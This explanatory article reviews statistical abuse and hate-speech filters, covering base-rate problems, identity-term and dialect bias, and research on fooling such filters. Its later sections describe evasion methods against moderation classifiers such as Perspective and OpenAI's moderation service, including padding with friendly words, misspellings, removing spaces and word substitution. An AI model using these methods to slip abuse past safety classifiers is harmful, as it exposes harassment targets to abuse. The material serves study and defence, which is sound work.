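The database held 4,029,343 messages. Most were lines of chat, and 474,599 were in-game messages, which work like e-mail. Moderators had confirmed 779 messages as abusive, about one in 5,200. The team compared these with 1,558 acceptable messages, picked at random from players with no confirmed reports against them.

A naive Bayes filter first decides whether a message is abusive based on the words it contains. That decision is one of 67 measurements of the message given to a support vector machine, a program that finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. The team didn't give the support vector machine the words directly because the vocabulary was far larger than the number of messages it could learn from.

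Many of the filter's other measurements are simple. It measures the proportion of capital letters, because people shout insults in capitals, and how much the message shrinks when compressed, which detects people who paste the same insult again and again. It also counts words from a list of insults, allowing for small misspellings, and words from the game's jargon, because players who are insulting each other seldom mention military units. The most unusual measurement compares how other players write just before and just after the message, in case an abusive message changes how they write.

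| Test messages | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Acceptable messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two acceptable messages for each abusive one | 68.3% | 76.4% | 72.1% | 18% |
| Equal numbers of each | 76.1% | 76.9% | 76.5% | 24% |

The last column follows from the others. In the first row, the filter caught 76.4% of 779 abusive messages, or 595. Those were 68.3% of everything it flagged, so it must also have flagged about 276 of the 1,558 acceptable messages.

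The filter in the second row is worse than the first, despite its higher F-measure. It catches almost the same share of abuse but wrongly flags a larger share of acceptable messages. Its precision is higher only because its test contained fewer acceptable messages to flag by mistake. On the two-to-one mix, its precision would drop to about 61% and its F-measure to 68%.

The team estimated that the naive Bayes decision made the largest contribution of any measurement, at 42.5%. The next four together contributed 15.9%. They were the number of insults from the list, the average word length, the change in other players' writing, and whether those players had written enough for a meaningful comparison. Removing any of the four made the F-measure drop sharply, so naive Bayes was not enough by itself. The measurements the team invented, together with more careful cleaning of the text, raised the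 F-measure by only 3.2 points over a standard set that already included naive Bayes.

### Four million messages

The mix of messages in the test is very different from the mix in the game, where there are about 5,171 acceptable messages for each abusive one. If the filter made errors at the same rates on the whole database, it would catch 595 abusive messages and wrongly flag about 714,000 acceptable ones. A moderator who read everything it flagged would find about one abusive message in every 1,200.

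Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one step. An abusive message is 4.3 times as likely as an acceptable one to set off the filter (76.4% divided by 17.7%). The prior odds that a message is abusive are 1 to 5,171, and a flag raises them to only about 1 to 1,200, so a flagged message is still almost certainly acceptable.

The estimate depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the error rates from the test would hold for the whole database. They would probably be worse, because the team took its acceptable messages only from players with clean records. Hot-tempered players who have been reported before also send plenty of acceptable messages, and these are the most likely to look like abuse.

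This also assumes that the 779 confirmed messages are all the abuse there was. Players surely don't report everything, so some of the 714,000 false alarms would be abuse that nobody reported. But even if there were ten times as much abuse as the moderators confirmed, only about one flagged message in 120 would be abusive.

The last assumption is that the threshold stays where it was in the test, where a third of the messages were abusive. The obvious remedy is to raise it. Papegnies and colleagues plotted precision against recall and found a short range where recall could rise without much loss of precision, but they thought they would need more data to find the best setting.

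The fall in recall at a higher threshold can be estimated with a rough model, which assumes that the scores of abusive and acceptable messages follow two separate bell curves of the same width. Under that assumption, the published error rates put the centres of the curves about 1.6 standard deviations apart, which is enough to work out the effect of any threshold.

| Acceptable messages wrongly flagged | Recall | Abusive messages caught, of 779 | False alarms | False alarms for each one caught |
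|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.7% (as tested) | 76% | 595 | 714,000 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 50% | 390 | 201,000 | 520 |
| 1% | 25% | 193 | 40,000 | 210 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 58 | 4,000 | 70 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 15 | 400 | 27 |

The lower rows may underestimate how much abuse the filter catches, because a few messages packed with slurs probably score much higher than a bell curve predicts. The experiment can't show whether this is so, since it had only 1,558 acceptable messages to test on, too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000.

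Even a filter with the much lower error rates that Graham reported for spam would catch about 775 of SpaceOrigin's abusive messages and wrongly flag about 2,600 others, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. Graham didn't have this problem because spam made up a large part of his mail.

Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot, ClueBot NG, is set to a false positive rate that its users will tolerate. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the user Crispy1989 explained that this rate was 0.25%, which most people accepted in return for removing over half of all vandalism. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot never acts on its Bayesian word scores alone but feeds them to a neural network, much as the SpaceOrigin filter passes its naive Bayes decision to a second program. A filter that did equally well on SpaceOrigin would catch about 390 abusive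 messages with some 10,000 false alarms. A moderator might be able to read that many messages, but the game couldn't delete them automatically.

SpaceOrigin may also have unusually little abuse. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. The SpaceOrigin filter's precision would be about 12% if 3% of messages were abusive, and under 0.5% if 0.1% were.

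The base rate of abuse can be much higher for one person than for a whole site. If half of the replies to a woman are abusive because a mob is attacking her, the same filter would be right about 81% of the time. This is a strong argument for a personal quarantine folder that she can switch on when she needs it, but not for a platform scanning everybody's messages all the time.

### Earlier tests and recent comparisons

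Smokey, the 1997 flame detector that Sahami and colleagues mention, came years before the SpaceOrigin study. In a test on 460 messages, it recognised 64% of the flames and 98% of the other messages, according to *Offensive Language Detection Using Multi-level Classification* by Razavi, Inkpen and colleagues, who built a naive Bayes flame filter in 2010.

One study tested filters on 1,525 texts, of which 487 were flames. Most of the texts came from Usenet, and the rest were sentences that people had typed to a company's interactive service. A simple naive Bayes filter caught 349 of the flames (72%) and wrongly flagged 102 of the 1,038 acceptable texts (10%). The researchers then kept only the 1,700 or so most informative words, ran naive Bayes again, and added a dictionary of about 2,700 insulting words and phrases, each weighted by severity. The finished system caught 93% of the flames and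 wrongly flagged 1.5% of the acceptable texts.

These figures are probably too good, because the team chose the informative words using all the texts, including the ones it then tested on. When it held back a separate test set, the full system caught 32 of 36 flames and wrongly flagged none of 86 acceptable texts. But with so few texts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean about 120,000 false alarms on SpaceOrigin. The system also agreed with the labels on about 97% of the texts, while pairs of human judges agreed with each other on only 92% of the Usenet messages. It must therefore have learned some of the labellers' habits.

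Kwok and Wang (2013), in *Locate the Hate*, used naive Bayes to separate racist tweets about Black people from other tweets. They collected racist examples with little effort from accounts whose owners presented themselves as racist, and their filter classified about 76% of tweets correctly.

All of these filters needed labelled examples, which a new site doesn't have. *The Bag of Communities* (Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that instead compares a post with the language of nine other communities, five of them abusive, such as 4chan, and four supportive, such as MetaFilter (Georgia Tech, 2017). The paper reports about 75% accuracy with no examples from the site being moderated, and 91% after the program had seen 100,000 posts judged by that site's moderators. Borrowed labels are a reasonable start, but the rise from 75% to 91% came from local ones, and 100,000 is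 far more than one person could supply.

By the 2020s, researchers were using naive Bayes mainly as a baseline, a simple method that a new one should beat. In *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi (2025) compared 38 versions of different models on messages that earlier researchers had labelled. On a combined set of 48,049 messages, the better of their two naive Bayes filters classified 82.5% correctly. RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, classified 91.5% correctly but still wrongly flagged about 10% of the acceptable messages. On SpaceOrigin, that would be about 400,000 messages.

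The same naive Bayes filter performed very differently across collections. Its error rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy, F-measure, precision and recall that Abusaqer and colleagues report.

| Collection | Share labelled hateful | Accuracy | Hateful messages caught | Acceptable messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,594 comments, some of them insulting | 26% | 77% | 20% | 2% |
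| The combined set | 58% | 82.5% | 87.5% | 24% |
| 24,783 tweets containing words from a list of hateful terms | 83% | 86% | 99% | 75% |

The filter let four out of five insults through on the first collection and flagged three out of four acceptable tweets on the last. In each case it mostly gave the answer that was more common in training. Accuracy is a poor measure of this bias, because approving every comment in the first collection would have scored 74%, and flagging every tweet in the last would have scored 83%. The bias probably arose because the researchers scaled down the word counts to discount common words, which leaves little evidence in a short comment to outweigh the prior odds. The other naive Bayes filter, which only recorded whether a word was present, caught about half of the insults in the first collection.

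*A Fusion of context-aware based BanglaBERT and Two-Layer Stacked LSTM Framework* (2026) compares Naive Bayes and four other older methods with neural networks on Bangla messages. The older methods classified between 82% and 89% of the messages correctly, and the neural networks did better. The most accurate of the older methods had an F-measure of only 76%.

### The abuse that words give away

The tweets in the last row of the table come from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017). They took about 25,000 tweets containing terms from a list of hateful language compiled by internet users, and had at least three people label each tweet as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. Only 5% were labeled hate speech, while 76% were labeled offensive, including tweets in which friends swore at each other or people quoted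 rap lyrics.

This weakens the case for a long blocklist more than it does for protocoach's short list of unmistakable insults. The 2017 team took a similar view and recommended that anyone who has to use a list keep it short and precise.

The team then trained a classifier to separate the three groups, choosing logistic regression because it did significantly better than naive Bayes. Both methods give each token a weight and add the weights up, so they tend to make the same kinds of mistake. Logistic regression, however, adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels, while naive Bayes works out each one separately. The classifier caught 61% of the hate speech, and 44% of what it labeled hate speech was labeled correctly.

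The filter did best on tweets that contained several racist or homophobic slurs. Slurs have high token weights because people seldom use them in acceptable messages, and each extra one adds to the score. The survey *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026) describes older machine-learning methods as good at catching overt profanity, slurs and direct threats. Earlier, Kwok and Wang had found that 86% of tweets classed as racist were classed that way because they contained offensive words.

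Stock insults such as "you idiot" and the copied text in the organised campaigns that Jeong describes are easy to catch for the same reason. The filter learns every word of the copied text from the first few copies that moderators label. The SpaceOrigin filter's compression measurement deals with messages that repeat one insult many times.

The filter misses abuse made of ordinary words. One tweet in the 2017 collection said only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to be alive in the United States. It contained no slur, and the classifier labelled it neither hateful nor offensive. Razavi and colleagues quote a Usenet flame that begins, "Do you find joy pouncing on strangers", and none of those words would have a high weight in any filter. A threat like "I know where you live" would get through too.

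The classifier also misses abuse of groups that rarely come up in its training data. It missed a tweet that contained a slur and called for Chinatown to be bulldozed. The slur is also an ordinary English word, and most of the racist tweets in the collection were about Black people, so the classifier had only a handful of examples of the word used as a slur.

Trolling is even harder to catch. The riders Hardaker studied were familiar with trolls who posed as polite beginners with a dying horse and asked questions in the same words as real beginners. More labelled examples wouldn't help a word-counting filter catch these trolls, because little or nothing in their wording sets them apart. Papegnies and colleagues note that a message can also be abusive only because of an earlier message or a history between two players, and they planned to study the network of who talks to whom next.

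Some of the filter's apparent errors are errors in the labels. One of the 2017 tweets asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" team name Redskins. Labellers marked it as hate speech, but the classifier called it merely offensive, which was closer to the truth. The researchers suspected that labellers had skimmed the tweets and reacted to single words, much as a word-counting filter does.

### "I am a gay man"

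Words other than slurs can also have high weights. The 2017 classifier also misclassified a tweet by a gay man who was delighted that an openly queer actor had won a leading role. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem in a program trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The program gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion.

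The cause is visible in the word counts, where "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The table gives token weights calculated from several of these counts, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test set. The weights are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | How many times as likely in a toxic comment | Token weight |
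|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 13 | +2.5 |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 9 | +2.2 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 6 | +1.8 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 | +0.8 |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.3 | +0.3 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.6 | −0.4 |

In the earlier example of an invented gaming site, "idiot" had a weight of +3.0. On these pages, naive Bayes would treat "gay" as almost as strong a sign of abuse. The prior odds that a Wikipedia comment is toxic are about 1 to 9.4, and multiplying them by 13 for "gay" gives odds of about 1.4 to 1. If the other words are neutral, naive Bayes would give "I am a gay man" a 58% chance of being toxic, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it.

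The counts and the arithmetic are correct. More than half of the comments that contained "gay" were toxic, because people on those pages used the word mostly as an insult. The filter goes wrong when it applies that average to a man describing himself as gay. A heterosexual man who stated his orientation would get a slightly lower score than if he hadn't mentioned it.

Dixon and colleagues tested a neural network, which can take account of neighbouring words, but it still learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity because the training data contained too few harmless uses. To correct this, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, with enough for each word overrepresented in toxic comments to bring the toxic share of the texts containing it down to the average. They also matched the passages by length, since toxic comments tended to be short. They did not have to label the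 passages, and 99.5% of the 1,000 they checked were harmless.

The team tested the result on 77,000 made-up sentences, half of them toxic, which put different identity words into the same templates, such as "I am a" and "I hate all". The program wrongly flagged harmless sentences more often for some identity words than for others, and the remedy reduced these differences by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages instead didn't reduce them. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The team also had to decide in advance which words to repair.

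In a naive Bayes filter, the same remedy would bring the weight of "gay" down to about zero. "I am a gay man" would then pass, but so would "you are so gay", because the filter gives "gay" the same weight in both sentences and the second has no other word that suggests abuse.

### African American English

Dialect causes a similar problem that is harder to repair because it involves many words and spellings at once. In a 2019 study, Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets, using logistic regression on words and short phrases. They applied each classifier to tweets from two large groups of users, one whose language resembled that of mostly Black neighbourhoods in the United States and the other that of mostly white neighbourhoods.

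In nearly every comparison, the classifiers flagged the first group's tweets more often. The one trained on the 2017 tweets marked 17% of the first group's tweets as offensive and 6.5% of the second group's. Another, trained on the largest collection, marked 18% and 8% as abusive. The only exception was one classifier's racism category, which it applied to almost no tweets from either group.

Token weights explain much of the gap. The variant of the n-word ending in "a" is usually harmless among African Americans, and it was fifteen times as common in the first group's tweets as in the second's. Researchers often collect abusive tweets by searching for words like this, so harmless tweets in African American English end up in the training data, where labellers may mark them as offensive. The filter then gives the word a high weight, and perhaps does the same for other features of the dialect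 that appear with it.

The groups might really differ in how often they post abuse, and the team couldn't check because it had no labels for these tweets. If anything, it expected the second group to post more racist abuse. When the team compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gaps usually shrank, but most of them remained. Among tweets containing the sexist insult "b*tch", one classifier labeled 7.4% of the first group's tweets and 2.7% of the second group's as hate speech.

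Most of these flags are probably wrong, because abuse is rare. If at most 3% of tweets are abusive, and the first group is no more abusive than average, at least five out of six tweets in the 18% are false alarms. The authors warned against using these collections to take action against users. A platform that deleted every flagged tweet would remove more than one in six tweets from the first group, compared with one in twelve from the second.

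## How a comment can be changed to get past the filter

Most of the comments in these tests came from people who were not trying to fool a filter. Someone who knows that a filter checks every comment will look for wording that lowers the score. If the filter adds up token weights, the writer can add words that count in the comment's favour or disguise words that count against it.

### Friendly words and misspelled insults

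On the invented gaming site, "you idiot" scores 0.75, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68. The filter flags any comment with a probability above 0.5, which means a score above zero. Adding "thanks", which has a weight of −2.08, lowers the score by nearly three times the 0.75 needed. "Thanks, you idiot" has a probability of 0.21, so it gets past the filter even though the insult is just as plain.

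The writer could misspell the insult instead. Readers still understand "idiiot", but the program has no entry for it in its table. If the program treats unknown tokens as neutral, the only evidence left is "you", and the probability falls from 0.68 to about 0.10.

The misspelling is also a bigger problem for a moderator who reads the comments in order of score. "Thanks, you idiot" scores 0.21, which still ranks it above a harmless comment that contains "you", but the misspelled version ranks level with the harmless one.

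The programmer could make the filter treat unknown tokens as suspicious by smoothing them like any other word. An unknown token would then have a rate of 1 in 1,002 in abusive comments and 1 in 19,002 in acceptable ones. That would make it about 19 times as likely in abuse, almost as strong a sign of abuse as "idiot". The filter would catch the misspelled insult, but it would also flag any comment that contained "you" and the name of a new player. Graham's rule treated unknown words as more likely to be innocent, and under it the misspelling cuts the score from 0.91 to 0.40.

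### What a friendly word is worth

The most careful measurements of padding come from e-mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. With two categories, maximum entropy is the same as the logistic regression that Davidson and colleagues chose for tweets. Lowd and Meek tested the filters on 10,000 messages that other users had received in the first eight days of May 2004.

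Lowd and Meek set both thresholds so that the filters wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail. They admitted that this sounds excessive, but attributed some of it to volunteers who had mislabelled their mail. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters became easier to beat, because blocked spam then scored closer to the threshold. A comment site where abuse is rare needs a false-positive rate far below 5%, so its abusive writers can get a blocked comment through with even smaller changes.

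To allow comparison between the filters, the weights were rescaled so that the median blocked spam sat one point above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through. The best single word had a weight of −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter.

A spammer who gets no feedback from the filter has to guess which words will make a message look legitimate. Lowd and Meek call this a passive attack. In their simplest version, adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had already been doing this and the filters had learned from it. But the result depends on the filter. According to *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a 2004 experiment by Wittel and Wu found that random words worked against the filter SpamBayes but not against CRM114.

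Common English words worked better than random ones, but a spammer needed about a thousand of them. The most effective guesses were words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam. Anyone could find these by comparing a public archive of spam with, for example, old Reuters news stories, which is nearly how a naive Bayes filter calculates its weights.

In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages and checks which ones arrive. He starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and changes the second, one word at a time, to be more like the first until the filter blocks it. He now has a message that only just counts as spam. He then adds each dictionary word to this message separately, and any word that gets it through is a "good word". A longer version also ranks the good words by strength.

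| Where the added words come from | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 | none |
| Words common in English and rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 | none |
| The first good words that testing finds | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| The best good words that testing finds | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

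The numbers show how many words were needed to get half of the blocked spam through, and the ranges cover four different samples of English. With the right sample, a spammer needed fewer than 150 words against either filter without any feedback, and fewer than 30 when he could send test messages.

Maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was easier to beat with test messages. It gives a few words very large weights, and a patient attacker can find them. Lowd and Meek retrained it with a setting that kept the weights smaller. Each attack then took 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

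They considered and rejected two other defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can hide the good words in a paragraph copied from a website. A filter could also sometimes give wrong answers to confuse anyone testing it, but the spammer can repeat each test, and the filter makes more mistakes for everybody else.

In Lowd and Meek's experiment, the attacker added words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 good ones until the message got through, giving up after 100. The attacks cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% with the first good words and by 87% with the best ones, and they cut the amount that maximum entropy blocked by more than 99%. Frequent retraining was the only remedy that worked. Lowd and Meek retrained the filters with 5,000 recent messages, including padded spam copied up to 100 times to give it more influence. Both filters then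 blocked about as much padded spam as they had blocked of the original spam, and they did no worse on spam without padding.

The invented gaming site shows why retraining works. Suppose moderators label another 100 abusive comments, all padded with "thanks". The word now appears in 110 of 1,100 abusive comments, or 10%, against 8% of acceptable ones. Its weight rises from −2.08 to +0.22, so adding it no longer helps an abusive comment get past the filter. However, it also no longer offsets a suspicious word in a polite comment.

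The padding in the retraining messages came from the same list as the padding in the test, so the result shows only that a filter can recover from a list it has been trained on. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. For retraining to work against trolling, a filter would also have to retrain faster than people who post abuse can find new spellings and code words.

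### Padding a short comment

A short comment contains less evidence for padding to outweigh than an e-mail does, so fewer added words can get it past the filter. The best word in the Hotmail experiment took a typical spam 13% of the way past naive Bayes, while adding "thanks" to "you idiot" is enough to get it past the gaming site's filter. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), a review of this research, describes an attack that greatly reduced a naive Bayes filter's accuracy with a single added word. Longer padding is harder to use in comments. A spammer can put 112 extra words at the bottom of an e-mail, where few people will look at them, but in a two-word comment they would be the first thing anyone noticed, and many sites limit the length of a post.

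The more abuse a comment contains, the more padding it needs to get past the filter. A comment with a second insult as strong as "idiot" would score 3.75, and adding both "thanks" and "game" would lower that only to 0.28, which is still above the threshold. So padding works best for brief, casual insults, since hiding a whole paragraph of slurs would take a similar length of pleasantries.

A spammer can justify thousands of test messages if his word list then gets millions of e-mails delivered. Somebody who wants to insult one person gains much less from testing, although he may not need many tests when one friendly word is enough. He can see at once whether the filter has deleted his comment, but not whether it has quarantined it, because only the recipient can open the quarantine folder. If everyone on the site has the same filter, however, he can open a second account and send the test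 messages to himself.

### Nine phrases on Perspective

In early 2017, Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores a comment's toxicity from 0% to 100%. Its website let anyone enter a phrase and see its score. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine of the site's sample phrases, which scored between 79% and 91%. They changed only the insulting words, by repeating or swapping a letter or by putting a full stop or spaces between letters. The scores fell to between 2% and 20%.

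Perspective used a neural network trained on millions of comments, each rated by a panel of ten people, but it still depended heavily on recognising the insult. Most misspelled and random words scored 34% for toxicity on their own, whatever the original word was. A change that hid a word in one phrase usually hid it in others too, so an attacker could build a list of altered words that worked and reuse them without further testing. Random misspellings were less effective against the system, so the attacker had to search for one that worked.

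The team also added the word "not". "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" scored 80%, and the version with "is not a moron" scored 65%. All nine negated phrases scored between 65% and 84%. The insulting word still raised the score when the sentence negated the insult, as it would in a word-counting filter.

A test of nine phrases on one day can't show how often such changes work, and Google soon improved Perspective. When Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tried the same altered phrases about a year later, the phrases scored between 38% and 94% for toxicity. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, a student project whose sources date from 2019, also found that the old disguises no longer worked, but that others did. When they removed the spaces from some 20,000 hateful tweets, about 80% of the tweets dropped out of the most toxic category. Swapping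 letters in the two most toxic words moved only 31%. Perspective returned no score for some heavily altered tweets, so a site using it would have to decide whether to publish comments that had no score.

### Seven classifiers and six attacks

Gröndahl and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, rebuilding seven hate speech classifiers from four earlier papers. One was the logistic regression that Davidson and colleagues had trained on 25,000 tweets. Five of the classifiers worked with whole words. The other two counted sequences of one to five characters and were trained on personal attacks from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

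The team then altered the hateful test messages in six ways, all of which a short program can automate. One attack swapped letters near the middle of words, and another replaced letters with digits. Two changed the spaces between words. The last two added 10 to 50 words to the end of the message, either common English words or words typical of the non-hateful messages in the training data.

The table gives the F-measure for three of the classifiers. The first number in each cell is the result under attack, and the second is the result after adversarial training, which means adding altered copies of the training messages, with their original labels, and retraining the classifier.

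| Change to the hateful messages | Logistic regression on characters | Logistic regression on words | Neural network on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Letters swapped | 0.60, then 0.71 | 0.30, then 0.42 | 0.40, then 0.66 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61, then 0.74 | 0.04, then 0.48 | 0.19, then 0.71 |
| Spaces inserted in words | 0.75, then 0.71 | 0.18, then 0.44 | 0.42, then 0.64 |
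| All spaces removed | 0.54, then 0.75 | 0.01, then 0.02 | 0.00, then 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48, then 0.68 | 0.48, then 0.44 | 0.27, then 0.68 |
| Non-hateful words added | 0.47, then 0.67 | 0.45, then 0.30 | 0.15, then 0.69 |

The classifiers were trained on different collections, so the drops within a column mean more than the differences between columns. Removing the spaces defeated every classifier that worked with words, because it turns the whole comment into one token that the classifier has never seen. Adversarial training can't help, because the altered copies also become single tokens, which are useful only if somebody posts exactly the same comment again.

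Padding a tweet with ordinary words had little effect on the logistic regression that used words. Most of the tweets in its training data that weren't hate speech were still offensive, so ordinary words didn't indicate that a tweet wasn't hate speech. The other six classifiers usually performed much worse on padded tweets.

The team finally combined the two approaches by removing all the spaces and adding the word "love". The F-measure of all five word-based classifiers fell to 0.01 or less, and the two character-based ones fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. On Perspective, the nine phrases from 2017 now scored between 15% and 37%, and comments scoring below 40% were considered unlikely to be toxic.

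Gröndahl and colleagues argue that padding shows why it is a basic mistake to treat hate speech like other sorting problems. Adding a slur to a polite message makes it hateful, and adding polite words to a hateful message doesn't make it polite. But a classifier measures how much of the message points each way, so polite words can offset the abuse. The argument applies exactly to naive Bayes, because the filter adds up a score for each word.

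### Attackers who never see the filter

Hosseini and colleagues could watch the score change as they typed, but Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, assumed that an attacker would have only public data. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on 1.8 million public comments and took the 50,000 words it most associated with toxicity. They disguised these words wherever they occurred in the test messages, and padded each message by repeating harmless phrases from it.

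When Wikipedia comments were disguised, the recall of a logistic regression that counted words fell from 82% to 34%, and that of BERT, a neural network like RoBERTa, fell from 91% to about 60%. On tweets, the regression's recall fell from 62% to 25% and BERT's from 72% to 34%. BERT's fuller model of language helped somewhat, but it still missed most of the disguised tweets.

The team also tested the two changes separately on BERT. Disguising words cut its recall on Wikipedia comments by 33%, and padding cut it by less than 4%. On tweets, the cuts were 57% and 10%. Padding had less effect because it only dilutes the evidence that a disguise removes. The padding tested was mild, though, since it reused words from the message and did not choose the friendliest ones.

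Newer systems have the same weakness. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) tested commercial moderation services, language models and specialised classifiers on altered text, and all lost 10 to 45 points of accuracy. On one kind of alteration, OpenAI's moderation service was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Careless typing can have a similar effect. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), deleting 15% of the characters at random cut the F-measure of a RoBERTa classifier by 21 points, to 76%.

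### Cleaning up the text

One defence is to correct altered spellings before the filter counts anything. Gröndahl and colleagues ran a spelling corrector over the messages with swapped letters. This raised the F-measure of the neural network in the table from 0.40 to 0.67, almost the original 0.70. The logistic regression on words recovered only about a third of its loss, rising from 0.30 to 0.37.

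Some disguises are easier to reverse. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, tested an attack that replaces letters with similar-looking symbols from other alphabets. Each symbol's official description includes the letter it resembles, so a program can look it up and restore the plain letter. This cut the average loss of accuracy from 37 points to 7. They also found that the "love" attack reduced the accuracy of a combination of three neural networks on offensive tweets from 66% to 2%, but only to 33% when they added a program that works out where the missing spaces belong. Two other classifiers that already did something similar lost 0 and 14 points.

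The newest result is in *Baszta*, where Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built a safety classifier for Polish text that people send to language models. Reversing altered spellings before classification recovered 6.9 points of F-measure on disguised messages and cut by two-thirds the number of decisions that the disguises changed, without any new training. The disguises were fixed in advance, so this doesn't show how well the clean-up would work against attackers who knew about it and chose spellings to survive it.

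Correcting the text creates false positives. Hosseini and colleagues expected spelling correctors to do this, and Kurita and colleagues give the example of "duck", which may be a disguised swear word or a bird. Ignoring spaces can also create false positives, because "this hit" then contains a swear word.

### Counting characters instead of words

A naive Bayes filter can count sequences of three letters instead of words, so "idiot" becomes "idi", "dio" and "iot". The misspelling "idiiot" still contains the first and last of these, which gives the filter some evidence where a word filter has none. The two character-based classifiers resisted attacks for the same reason. Inserting spaces didn't hurt them, and no single attack defeated them completely.

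Character-based filters were still vulnerable when an attacker removed the spaces from a comment. Gröndahl and colleagues countered this simply by removing all spaces from both the training and test messages, so an attacker had none left to tamper with. This lowered the F-measure by at most 0.03. A word-based filter can't use this remedy because it needs the spaces to find its tokens.

Using character sequences does not protect against padding, which cut the F-measure of both classifiers from 0.75 to 0.50 or less. It would also further exaggerate a naive Bayes filter's probabilities, because the three sequences in "idiot" nearly always occur together.

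### Training on disguised messages

In experiments by Gröndahl and colleagues, adversarial training recovered much of the lost performance. It worked best when letters were replaced with digits, because each letter always became the same digit. It worked less well on swapped letters and inserted spaces, because a long word can be altered in too many ways for the training messages to include them all.

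Kurita and colleagues found that training on altered messages raised BERT's recall on disguised Wikipedia comments from 60% to 77%, and the logistic regression's from 34% to 63%. On ordinary comments, BERT's recall stayed at about 90%, but its F-measure fell from 0.685 to 0.653. This implies that its precision fell from about 55% to 51%, so it would wrongly flag roughly 15% more acceptable comments, even when nobody was trying to fool the filter.

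The gains are probably overstated, because the same program altered both the training and test messages. A real attacker would not share his list of alterations. Even when trained on the kinds of alteration used in the test, a Korean classifier in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) still misclassified 27% to 36% of altered messages, depending on the kind of alteration.

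Kurita and colleagues trained a network to guess the original word from the disguised one and the words around it, which is one way to tell a disguised "duck" from an ordinary one. The network did better than BERT on disguised words and worse on padded comments. Averaging the two models' predictions worked best, with a recall of 80% on disguised Wikipedia comments after adversarial training, still well below the 91% that BERT reached on plain ones.

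### A filter without friendly words

Gröndahl and colleagues suggest looking only for signs of hate and ignoring everything else. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) had already done this for spam and malicious software in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a classifier with no negative weights. Friendly words still help to set the threshold during training, but they don't affect the score of a new message. Adding words therefore can't lower the score, and even an attacker who knew all the weights got none of the blocked spam through that way.

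If the gaming site's filter ignored its negative weights, "thanks for the game you idiot" would score 0.68, the same as "you idiot". But the filter would also flag "thanks for the game, I played like an idiot", which would score 0.51. The ordinary filter gives that comment 0.03 because the friendly words outweigh the insult. Fleshman and colleagues expected this defence to reduce accuracy on most problems, but thought the loss acceptable where attacks are common. The defence works only against added words, so a misspelling gets past the filter as easily as before.

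The 2025 review describes a less drastic option, in which the filter splits a message into parts and treats the whole as spam if any part looks like spam. Friendly words in one part therefore can't make up for an insult in another. In experiments, this method resisted good word attacks better than naive Bayes and logistic regression did. It suits long e-mails better than a five-word comment, which has hardly any parts to separate.

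### Replacing the insult

Most of these defences depend on the insult still being there in some damaged form. Rusert and colleagues tried an attack that replaces it with a different word. The attacker doesn't need access to the site's classifier, only to another that can stand in for it. He finds the word that contributes most to the stand-in's decision and tries replacing it with words used in similar ways until the message passes.

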